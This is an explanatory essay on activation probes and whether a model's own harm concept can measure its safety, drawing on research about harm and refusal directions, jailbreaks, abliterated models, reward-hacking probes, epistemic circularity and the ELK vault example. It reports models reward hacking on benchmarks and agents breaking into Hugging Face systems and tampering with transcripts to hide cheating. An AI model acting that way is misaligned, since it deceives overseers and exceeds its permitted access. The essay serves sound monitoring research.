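# Can a Model's Own Learned Concepts Serve as the Yardstick for Its Own Safety?

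## How a model's concepts are read, and where the circle lies

Activation monitoring checks the safety of a language model by reading the numbers it computes while it processes text. A request for a bread recipe produces different numbers from a request for a nerve-gas recipe, and fairly simple statistics can detect the difference. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind now runs in its main model, Gemini, to catch users who want help with cyberattacks.

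A model learns to distinguish harmful from harmless in the same training that shapes when it answers and when it refuses. Anyone who builds a monitor on that distinction is judging the model by a standard the model itself learned. Researchers disagree about how much this circularity matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a model's concepts are read.

### Activations and training

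A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the numbers in a running list for that token. An *activation* is a token's list after a given layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation holds 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

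What a layer computes depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, which turns the base model into an assistant. Most developers then add stages in which the model learns from comparisons between answers, or from rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model that went through pretraining, "midtraining", supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Some developers publish the model as it stood after each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these versions to follow internal changes from base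 model to finished assistant.

Models learn to refuse mostly in these later stages. They may well learn what is dangerous earlier, during pretraining, because the pretraining text is full of writing about danger.

### From two piles of prompts to a direction

The usual way to find a concept inside a model is the *difference of means*. It starts with two sets of examples, here harmful and harmless prompts. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records each prompt's activation at one layer, and averages the activations in each set. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives a *concept direction*, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$.

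Here is a two-dimensional example with invented numbers. Suppose three harmless prompts have the activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2), and three harmful prompts have (5, 4), (6, 6) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 5). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). The score of a new prompt with activation (x, y) is 0.8x + 0.6y, which measures how far along the direction the prompt lies. The harmless mean scores 2.8 and the harmful mean 7.8. The midpoint, 5.3, is a natural first choice of threshold.

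Seven new prompts now arrive:

| New prompt | True class | Activation | Score | Above 5.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give three tips for staying healthy | harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | no |
| Translate this menu into French | harmless | (2, 3) | 3.4 | no |
| Explain how vaccines work | harmless | (3, 2) | 3.6 | no |
| How can I kill a Python process? | harmless | (5, 3) | 5.8 | yes |
| Write a friendly note to trick a colleague out of a password | harmful | (4, 4) | 5.6 | yes |
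| How do I break into my neighbour's wifi? | harmful | (6, 5) | 7.8 | yes |
| How can I kill a person? | harmful | (7, 6) | 9.2 | yes |

The Python question is about closing a stuck program, so flagging it is a false alarm. Real probes also produce false alarms like this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), probes on four base models flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

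The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags, here one in four. If the threshold were raised to 5.7, the monitor would still flag the Python question and would now miss the password note. At 5.9 the false alarm goes away, but the monitor still misses the password note. No threshold sorts all seven items correctly, because one harmless prompt scores higher than one harmful prompt. *AUROC* measures this overlap as the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The table holds 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the harmful item scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

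AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but not very informative about what users will experience. Measuring that requires a false-alarm budget. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces (records of an AI agent at work) and then caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in held-out test traces. Even that budget would allow 50,000 false alarms per million benign traces. Comparisons between monitors also need a common budget, because any monitor catches more by flagging more, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*.

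A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. The difference of means with a threshold is about the simplest. Many researchers prefer logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the two groups of examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how that search can mislead, using the concept of truth in statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". If a second feature varies among the statements and its direction partly overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression tilts its own direction away from the truth direction to avoid interference and sort the examples better. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the difference of means found directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

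A direction can separate two sets of prompts without affecting what the model does, so researchers test its causal influence by *steering*. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and look for a change in behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No", but adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding a refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, which is some evidence that the two directions differ. The harm direction can therefore influence these models' answers, but steering alone cannot establish that the models rely on it when nobody intervenes.

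### Who supplies the parts of a monitor

A working monitor has four parts: labels, a representation, a readout and an action.

The labels record which training examples count as harmful, and they can come from people or another model. XSTest, a test set that pairs the Python question with the question about killing a person, labels prompts by what a well-calibrated model should refuse. These labels set a standard for a model's conduct as much as they define harm, and the two may differ.

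The representation is whatever the model's activations contain, and nobody designs it. Engineers design the readout by choosing the layer, token position and type of probe, then fit the probe's weights to labeled data. These design choices can determine whether a monitor works at all. For example, averaging scores over a very long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues tried probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead.

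The operator decides what action to take on a probe's score, and at what threshold. In *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, a probe can stop a request before the model produces its next token. A gentler option is to send doubtful cases to a second, more expensive judge. Kramár and colleagues trusted their probe when its score was very high or very low and passed the 8% of cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

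So people outside the model can control three of the parts. The representation has to come from the model, because otherwise there would be no reason to examine its internals.

### Where the circle closes

The most avoidable circle comes from how developers choose training examples. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on their harm direction. According to Mishra and colleagues, who reproduced it, the original recipe uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless requests that it answered. This leaves out every harmful request that the model answered. If the model tends to answer politely worded requests for help with fraud, the monitor's training set will lack the examples it needs to detect them. Developers can break this circle by choosing examples without regard to whether the model refused or answered them.

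Better labels do not remove entanglement. A model with safety training refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction from the harmless pile to the harmful pile may also run from "about to answer" to "about to refuse". Subtraction cannot distinguish the two. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracted the mean for 450 harmless prompts from the mean for 450 harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues made the same kind of subtraction, at the last token of the user's instruction, and called the result harmfulness. Mishra and colleagues write the general case as

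$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the monitor's score for a prompt $x$, $J$ is a judgement of the request, $P$ reflects how likely this model is to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Researchers cannot simply solve for $a$ and $b$, because $J$ and $P$ draw on many of the same features of the request. But the balance matters a great deal. If $b$ dominates, a clever framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and the monitor cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. It can still look excellent on ordinary test sets, where harm and refusal nearly always go together. Some developers even want the two tied: *HARC* (2026) is a fine-tuning method that deliberately couples the harm and refusal directions in order to make models more resistant to attack.

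Shared training is the hardest source of circularity to avoid. Even if people chose the labels and the direction has nothing to do with refusal, the probe still reads activations that the model's weights produce, and fine-tuning changes those weights. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model on sales conversations that routinely mislead customers, the model may become more willing to mislead, and its activations may also stop marking deception as harmful. A *frozen probe*, which stays unchanged while the model trains further, would then detect no problem.

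That is possible, and its likelihood is an empirical question. In the models Tsatsos studied, later training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, yet frozen probes lost almost no accuracy on XSTest. A concept can evidently move and still be readable. But this was ordinary training to make assistants and reasoning models, with no attempt to alter the models' values.

### Reading a model and asking it

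A more direct way to use a model's concept of harm is to show the model some text and ask whether it is harmful. But the answer is itself part of the model's behavior, and the setting can bias it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code patches. When a model rated patches for correctness in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When it rated a patch in the same reply where it wrote the patch, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because it rated broken patches higher. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect.

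A probe skips that step, since the engineer fits the readout to outside labels and the model does not have to report anything. In tests for sabotage by AI agents, *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that a probe had a higher AUROC than monitors that read the text of each step, and a higher catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the probe still depends on what the model learned in training, and the training may already contain verdicts of this kind.

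*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model's own judgement as a training standard. The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The assistant criticised each answer using a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and then rewrote the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and a feedback model, typically a pretrained language model, chose the less harmful of each pair according to one of the principles. These 182,831 comparisons were the only labels for harmlessness. Another model learned to predict the feedback model's preferences, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

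People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models and rated the new ones as less harmful than models that had learned from human feedback. Still, if the feedback model underrated some kind of harm, the reward would have underrated it too. Bai and colleagues also found that training too hard on such a reward made the models overly harsh, or led them to attach stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The practice has since grown. Anthropic, where the method originated, wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude produces training conversations and ranks possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. A harm concept that researchers read from a model today may therefore come partly from an earlier model's judgments about harm.

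### The question

Suppose a model's conduct and its concept of harm come from the same training, and a probe reads a score from that concept. Does the score rank cases as well-informed people would, and does it still do so when the model's conduct goes wrong? High average accuracy answers only the first question, because a monitor can be right in almost every case and still fail whenever the model does.

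Some researchers expect that models learn a broadly human concept of harm and that this concept stays separate from their decisions about what to do, so it remains a sound standard even when the model behaves badly. Others hold that a system cannot be measured by its own concepts, because whatever corrupts its behavior can also corrupt the concepts, and no internal reading would reveal it. Still others would treat the concept as an instrument like a thermometer, which people don't have to trust on principle but must check against outside cases, and check again whenever the model changes.

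## The view that a model's concept of harm is a sound standard

Holders of this view think a language model learns what harm is much as it learns what a bridge is, by predicting large amounts of people's writing about it. Later training shapes what the model does with that knowledge. If that training goes badly, the model may help with fraud or cheat on its tests, but its activations will still differ between fraud and honest dealing, and a probe can detect the difference.

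The theoretical arguments for this view come from people who were writing about what AI systems will want and had no particular interest in probes. The experiments come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models.

### Why a model and a person might share concepts

A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, each with its own position and speed. Someone across the room who wants to know whether the box will burst can ignore nearly all of that detail and check the pressure. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that most high-level human concepts are likewise short summaries of what matters about a thing at a distance.

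Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that such a short summary exists for most physical systems. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, a language model and a person who have learned about the same world should divide it into similar concepts, even if their internal workings differ greatly.

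A year earlier, Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) argued that a system that learns to predict the world might also learn a concept of human values, because so much of what people do depends on their values. Developers could then train it further on imperfect examples of good behaviour, and it might use the concept it already had instead of learning the flaws in the examples. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance.

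That low figure is for a system that ends up *acting* on the concept. A monitor only requires that the concept exist, match the human one closely enough and be readable from outside, so someone can doubt alignment by default and still accept the concept as a yardstick.

Wentworth has also clarified that his claim is about the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things in the world that people care about. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. Harm seems to involve both. Poisoning is a matter of chemicals and bodies, and a model could hardly predict text about medicine or crime without some grasp of it. But whether a joke demeans someone, or whether a lesson in picking locks is too dangerous to give, depends on people's value judgments. The theory therefore supports a shared concept of injury more firmly than one of wrongdoing.

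A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* made a similar objection, arguing that a concept is natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. That is plausible for "trees" but less so for "justice", since human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how people learn a word's meaning from a few examples. It would also mean that a hundred labelled prompts might be enough for a probe to find the human concept rather than a similar one. But the reply does not show that justice or harm is a natural concept.

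Even if harm is a peculiarly human notion, a language model may still learn it, because the model is trained to predict human writing. Another commenter, who thought the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false", pointed out that a system trained on human artifacts, such as pictures with English captions, has to learn English-language categories to predict the captions. This should apply even more strongly to a model trained on text. Such a model could learn what people mean by harm much as a historian can learn what a duelling aristocrat meant by honour without sharing the ideal.

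*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a more cautious version, by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they faced similar pressures, although their ancestors were very different. Minds that learn in similar environments under similar pressures may converge in the same way, but this convergence could be "fragile under changes in architecture, training pressure, or optimization regime". On this version, a model's concept of harm might be a sound standard for models trained much like today's, but its soundness would have to be reassessed for each new training method.

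### Concepts before motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds an argument in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith points out that a model has to learn what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early, during pretraining on human writing, before developers train it to have any of these qualities. Evolution, by contrast, could not have shaped human motives around the concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in spreading one's genes, including through relatives), because humans had no such concept until recently.

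Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that human-like concepts will structure a model's motives, though he adds the standard caveat that "the genie knows but doesn't care", meaning that a model can understand what humans value without being motivated by it. He also finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look quite alien if anyone fully understood them.

The caveat does little to weaken the case for monitoring. A genie that knows and doesn't care is dangerous, but people who could read what it knows would have a good way to check on it. The view even depends on a gap between the harm a model recognises and the harm it avoids. If a model always avoided the harm it recognised, a monitor based on its concept of harm would add nothing.

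Another of Carlsmith's warnings is more awkward for holders of this view. Interpretability researchers often find concepts that people can understand, but this evidence has serious selection effects. These are easy to see with probes, because the researcher chooses the concept and supplies the labels.

Maruyama and Pace provide some evidence on the timing. They examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 at 39 points in its training and computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations. In their first test, the AUROC was very high almost from the start, before the model had learned anything. This was because the harmful and harmless prompts used different words, and even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words. They then compared harmful prompts with copies that kept the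 sentence structure but replaced the harmful content. On this test the untrained model scored near chance, and scores mostly rose as training went on.

They also took directions from earlier points in training and used them to steer the finished model. The earliest directions could not control refusals reliably and tended to make the model produce gibberish. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed how often the model refused, modestly but predictably. Something usable as a harm concept therefore seems to exist well before anyone trains the model to refuse, as Carlsmith's argument would suggest. But the largest single shift in the directions came between the base model and the instruction-tuned model, and directions from after that point steered the model much more strongly. Later training evidently changes the concept itself, in addition to any effect it has on how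 the model behaves.

### Harm and refusal at two places in the prompt

The best-known evidence for the view comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied whether models represent harm separately from their decision to refuse. Chat software puts each request in a template that adds a few fixed markers after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these markers were missing. The model has processed the whole request by the user's last word, so the decision to refuse seemed to form, at least in some cases, while it processed the markers.

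They therefore compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and one of harmless requests that it had answered. Then they looked at the model's mistakes. A harmful request that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful requests if the position carries information about harm, and near the answered harmless requests if it carries information about the model's decision.

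Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of mistake grouped by whether the model had answered or refused. No neighbouring position the researchers tried showed the grouping by harmfulness in every model.

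The researchers raised another possible explanation. The end of the prompt might also carry a judgement of harm, and the model might answer a harmful request because that judgement was wrong. Steering with ordinary requests could not show which explanation was right, because adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different answers.

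Their solution was the reply-inversion test, part of which appeared above as an example of steering. It puts a request into a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake", asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should now use a word of agreement, while a push towards refusing should favour "No". Zhao and colleagues ran the test in both directions:

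| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harm direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction makes the model decline an ordinary request but say "Certainly" here, so a simple push towards negative words cannot explain its effect. For the refusal direction, the bomb is more informative than the cake, where the answer was already "No" and a push towards "No" would not show. With the bomb, the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". That makes no sense as a judgement about bombs, but it is expected if the direction mainly triggers words of refusal.

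In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *HARC* later reported that the two also diverge in certain layers of newer models, with the same structure in five model families. Maruyama and Pace saw a related asymmetry when they steered Olmo 3. Adding a harm direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only slightly from the usual 31%. This fits the idea that harm is one of several inputs to refusal.

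A model's concept of harm seems less unified than the word "harm" suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In Olmo 3, the direction for privacy violations stayed well separated from the other harm directions throughout training. Perhaps models recognise many kinds of harm and have one main way of refusing. That would fit Wentworth's claim about inputs, since poison and a leaked address are very different things in the world. It would also mean that a probe trained on violence may be poor at detecting privacy violations.

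### When the model's conduct goes wrong

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. When Zhao and colleagues gave models jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. In those cases, the models answered requests that their activations still represented as harmful.

Latent Guard tries to exploit this. Mishra and colleagues spell out how it scores a prompt, which amounts to an average over layers:

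$$\text{score} = \frac{(p_0 - q_0) + (p_1 - q_1) + \dots + (p_L - q_L)}{L+1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and the subscript gives the layer, with 0 for the input to the first one. At each layer, $p$ is the cosine between the prompt's activation and the average activation of the harmful training examples, and $q$ is the same for the harmless examples. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The difference $p - q$ therefore measures how much more the prompt resembles the harmful average than the harmless one. If three layers give differences of +0.06, −0.01 and +0.04, their average is +0.03, and Latent Guard flags the prompt because the average is at or above zero.

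Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The largest difference was on harmful requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, of which Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%. Qwen2 had failed to refuse these requests, so Latent Guard, using only two averages per layer, was recovering information that the model's behaviour did not reveal.

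Persuasion was an unusually favourable test for Latent Guard, however. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.959 for Latent Guard and 0.994 for Llama Guard 3 on a mixture of cleanly formatted prompts. Latent Guard did worse still in a later retest by Mishra and colleagues, which allowed it no more false alarms than the model's own refusals produced.

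Deliberate retraining is a harder test of the view than a clever prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this changed the models' behavior but had little effect on their internal concept of harm. If this holds generally, a company could use a model's own concept of harm to detect tampering.

Llorente-Saguer obtained a similar result without retraining, using *abliterated* models, whose makers removed the refusal direction from the weights. The study covered 12 small models: a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated version from each of four families. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected about 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The abliterated models scored within 0.003 AUROC of their instruction-tuned counterparts. Base models did nearly as well, which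 again suggests that the concept does not depend on training a model to refuse.

Such scores can overstate how well a probe detects harm. In Llorente-Saguer's raw data, every harmful prompt from one standard collection ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before running the experiments, but the prompts were still single requests in clean English, very different from the disguised requests a monitor has to detect. Two methods of reading the same layer also found harm directions 73° apart, although both were accurate. The results are good evidence that harm can still be read from a model that no longer refuses, but weaker evidence that each model has a single concept of harm.

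Fine-tuning a model to comply and removing its refusal direction both change how it responds to harmful requests, but there is little reason to expect either to change how it represents harm.

### A signal that accompanies cheating

Concepts other than harm could also serve as a yardstick. One is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. Between 50% and 96% of attempts involved reward hacking, depending on the model and the benchmark. In these attempts, models recognised they were in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied memorised solutions instead of working the problem out. Some of this behaviour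 is milder than finding the answer key, so the figures are not rates of outright sabotage.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made some simple synthetic code examples and used the difference of means to find a direction for cheating. To check what it represented, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who might design machines to do well on speed tests without being fast at anything else. Another was about an image-processing system that had used a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later.

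These passages are probably the best support for Wentworth's theory in any of the experiments. The direction was derived from examples of code, while the passages were ordinary prose about hardware and aerial photographs. Both involved gaming a measure, an idea people have their own name for, Goodhart's law. A direction that reflected only some quirk of the code would be unlikely to match these passages.

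Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Such monitors use a second language model to read the first model's step-by-step reasoning, and they depend on the first model recording its reasoning honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. People who hold this view think an internal standard should be most useful in such cases, where the model behaves badly and its account of its behavior is unreliable, but its activations still register cheating.

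*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also found that activations reliably distinguished reward hacking from benign behaviour in several model families, often from early in the model's reasoning. Both studies show that a readable signal accompanies cheating. Saying that the model "knows" it is cheating is a stronger claim, and it would best support the view if the same signal also appeared in a model that had a reason to hide it.

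### What the view predicts

People who hold this view argue that the concept of harm should survive even in a model that works against its developers. To deceive people about a harmful plan, a model has to predict what they would object to, just as a forger has to know what a genuine signature looks like. This argument is strongest for harm that a model pursues or hides. It is weaker for harm that a model has stopped treating as important, since the model's work may not require it to tell that harm apart from harmless outcomes.

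The view makes a definite prediction on each of five questions:

| Question | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the concept match human judgement? | Scores rank requests as well-informed people would, even when the wording is unfamiliar | Scores mostly follow alarming words |
| Is it independent of the model's behaviour? | A harmful request scores high whether the model answers or refuses it | Scores follow the model's own refusals |
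| Does it survive fine-tuning? | The direction may rotate, but harm stays readable | Even a newly fitted probe loses the distinction |
| Does it survive a change of values? | A model that now endorses some harm still represents it as harm | Harm that the model endorses scores as harmless |
| Does it survive deception and training pressure? | The signal appears during lying or cheating, even when the written reasoning hides it | The model lies or cheats while the signal stays low |

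## The view that a system cannot be measured by its own concepts

Most of the evidence for using a model's concept of harm comes from cases that people could judge for themselves. Researchers already knew which prompts asked how to make a bomb and which asked how to make a cake, so they could check whether a probe had sorted them correctly. People who reject the concept as a yardstick can accept this evidence. They worry about cases where nobody knows the right answer, because a monitor would be most useful there and there would be nothing outside the model to check its concepts against.

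Part of the case for this view comes from an old problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The rest comes from AI safety research on whether training can make a system report what it knows, and whether its concepts correspond to human ones at all.

### Gauges and newspapers

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. This helps only if they remember the page accurately, which they cannot test by memory alone. Wittgenstein compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that a report is true. Comparing copies would expose a smudged line in one of them, but not the journalist's mistakes, which appear in every copy. Probes have the same limit. If five probes on one model agree that a request is harmless, that is some evidence that engineers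 fitted them well, but much weaker evidence that the request is harmless, because all five may rely on activations that do not distinguish this kind of harm.

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. His hand would be there whatever his height. A model's harm scores could be uninformative in the same way if training shifted its concept of harm and its behavior together.

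The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a more detailed case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When she sees the gauge read "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right this time. She does the same when it reads "half" and "empty". After a few weeks the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

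Vogel calls this *bootstrapping*. A gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record. But Roxanne's gauge really is reliable, so every step she takes is justified according to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Vogel thinks this counts against reliabilism. Briesen (2013), in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, points out that she left out an independent check, such as putting a dipstick in the tank.

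A developer could make Roxanne's mistake without noticing. Suppose a company has its model label 10,000 requests as harmful or harmless, fits a probe to the same model's activations using some of those labels, and tests the probe on the rest. An AUROC of 0.99 would show that the probe agrees with the model's own labels. If the model has learned to treat misleading sales talk as harmless, it will label it that way, the probe will give it a low score, and the company will count that score as correct.

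### All checking ends somewhere

The obvious reply is that Roxanne needs her eyes to read the dipstick, and she has never checked her eyes without using them. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines this problem in sense perception. Someone could check a large sample of beliefs based on perception and find that 97% were true, but checking them means looking again, reading an instrument or examining a photograph, all of which rely on perception. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use beliefs from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all plausibly basic.

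Alston concludes that a person who sees a tree can be justified in believing it is there without first proving that vision is reliable, and can then use many such beliefs as evidence that vision is reliable. This circular argument cannot persuade someone who doubts perception. Alston later added that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same kind of argument, so it does not help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his position on the subject as "surprisingly divided".

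People could never learn anything if they had to avoid all circularity. They would have to establish that a source was reliable before learning from it, which would require a second source, then a third to establish that the second was reliable, and so on. People's judgements of harm also rest on human concepts that nobody can check from outside human thought, so if circularity alone disqualified a yardstick, it would also disqualify the people who label the test cases.

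So some circles must be tolerable, and one way to identify them is to ask whether the check could have exposed an error. Roxanne's check could not have, but using vision to check vision can expose at least some kinds of error. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. A systematic error might never show up this way. Similarly, comparing probes on one model can reveal noise but not a blind spot that all the probes share.

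Having a reason to doubt the model's concepts also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone with grounds to distrust their colour vision cannot restore their confidence by looking at more colours. Developers have such grounds, because Maruyama and Pace found that later training shifted the harm directions in Olmo 3.

Finally, a model's concept of harm is not basic in Alston's sense, because people have other ways of finding out what is harmful. They can label examples themselves, run suspicious code in isolation, or observe whether anyone is hurt. The circularity argument therefore shows that the concept needs support from elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out using the concept as a measure.

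The philosopher David James Barnett thinks instead that Roxanne's mistake is relying on a questionable source at all, and that using that source to check itself is only a special case. If he is right, a company gains nothing by avoiding using a probe to assess its own reliability. As long as that reliability is in doubt, a low score for a stranger's email deserves no more trust than a low score for the model's own plans.

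### The guarded diamond

It is harder to know what to do when no independent check is available. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system controls many sensors and moving parts in the vault to protect a diamond. The vault's owners can watch the room through a camera, but the system's plans are often too complicated for them to follow.

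The system includes a *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed plan. People judge some of the predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage the second model rates highly. But a plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a picture in front of the lens, also produces footage that looks good.

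To predict such footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it should contain that information somewhere. Christiano and colleagues propose extracting the information with a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A harm probe is in effect a very small reporter, since it reads activations and is trained on human-labelled examples.

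People can label only situations that they understand, so two very different reporters could fit all of the labels. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan.

| What happens | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
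| Nobody touches the diamond | present | present | present |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it behind a badly placed photograph | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it after perfect tampering with the camera | none in training; people would say "present" | gone | present |

The first three rows represent the training data. Both reporters get them right, so training error cannot distinguish between them. Mistaken labels would favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and a convincing fake fools them in ten. The direct translator would disagree with those ten labels and score 99%, while the human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and score 100%.

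Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the footage, since the operator knows what the trick was. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead simulate an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

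"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only needs to find the diamond, so the translator might be simpler. However, the complexity of human reasoning is fixed, while translation could become more complicated with no obvious limit as predictors grow. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but the report gives no version that is sure to succeed.

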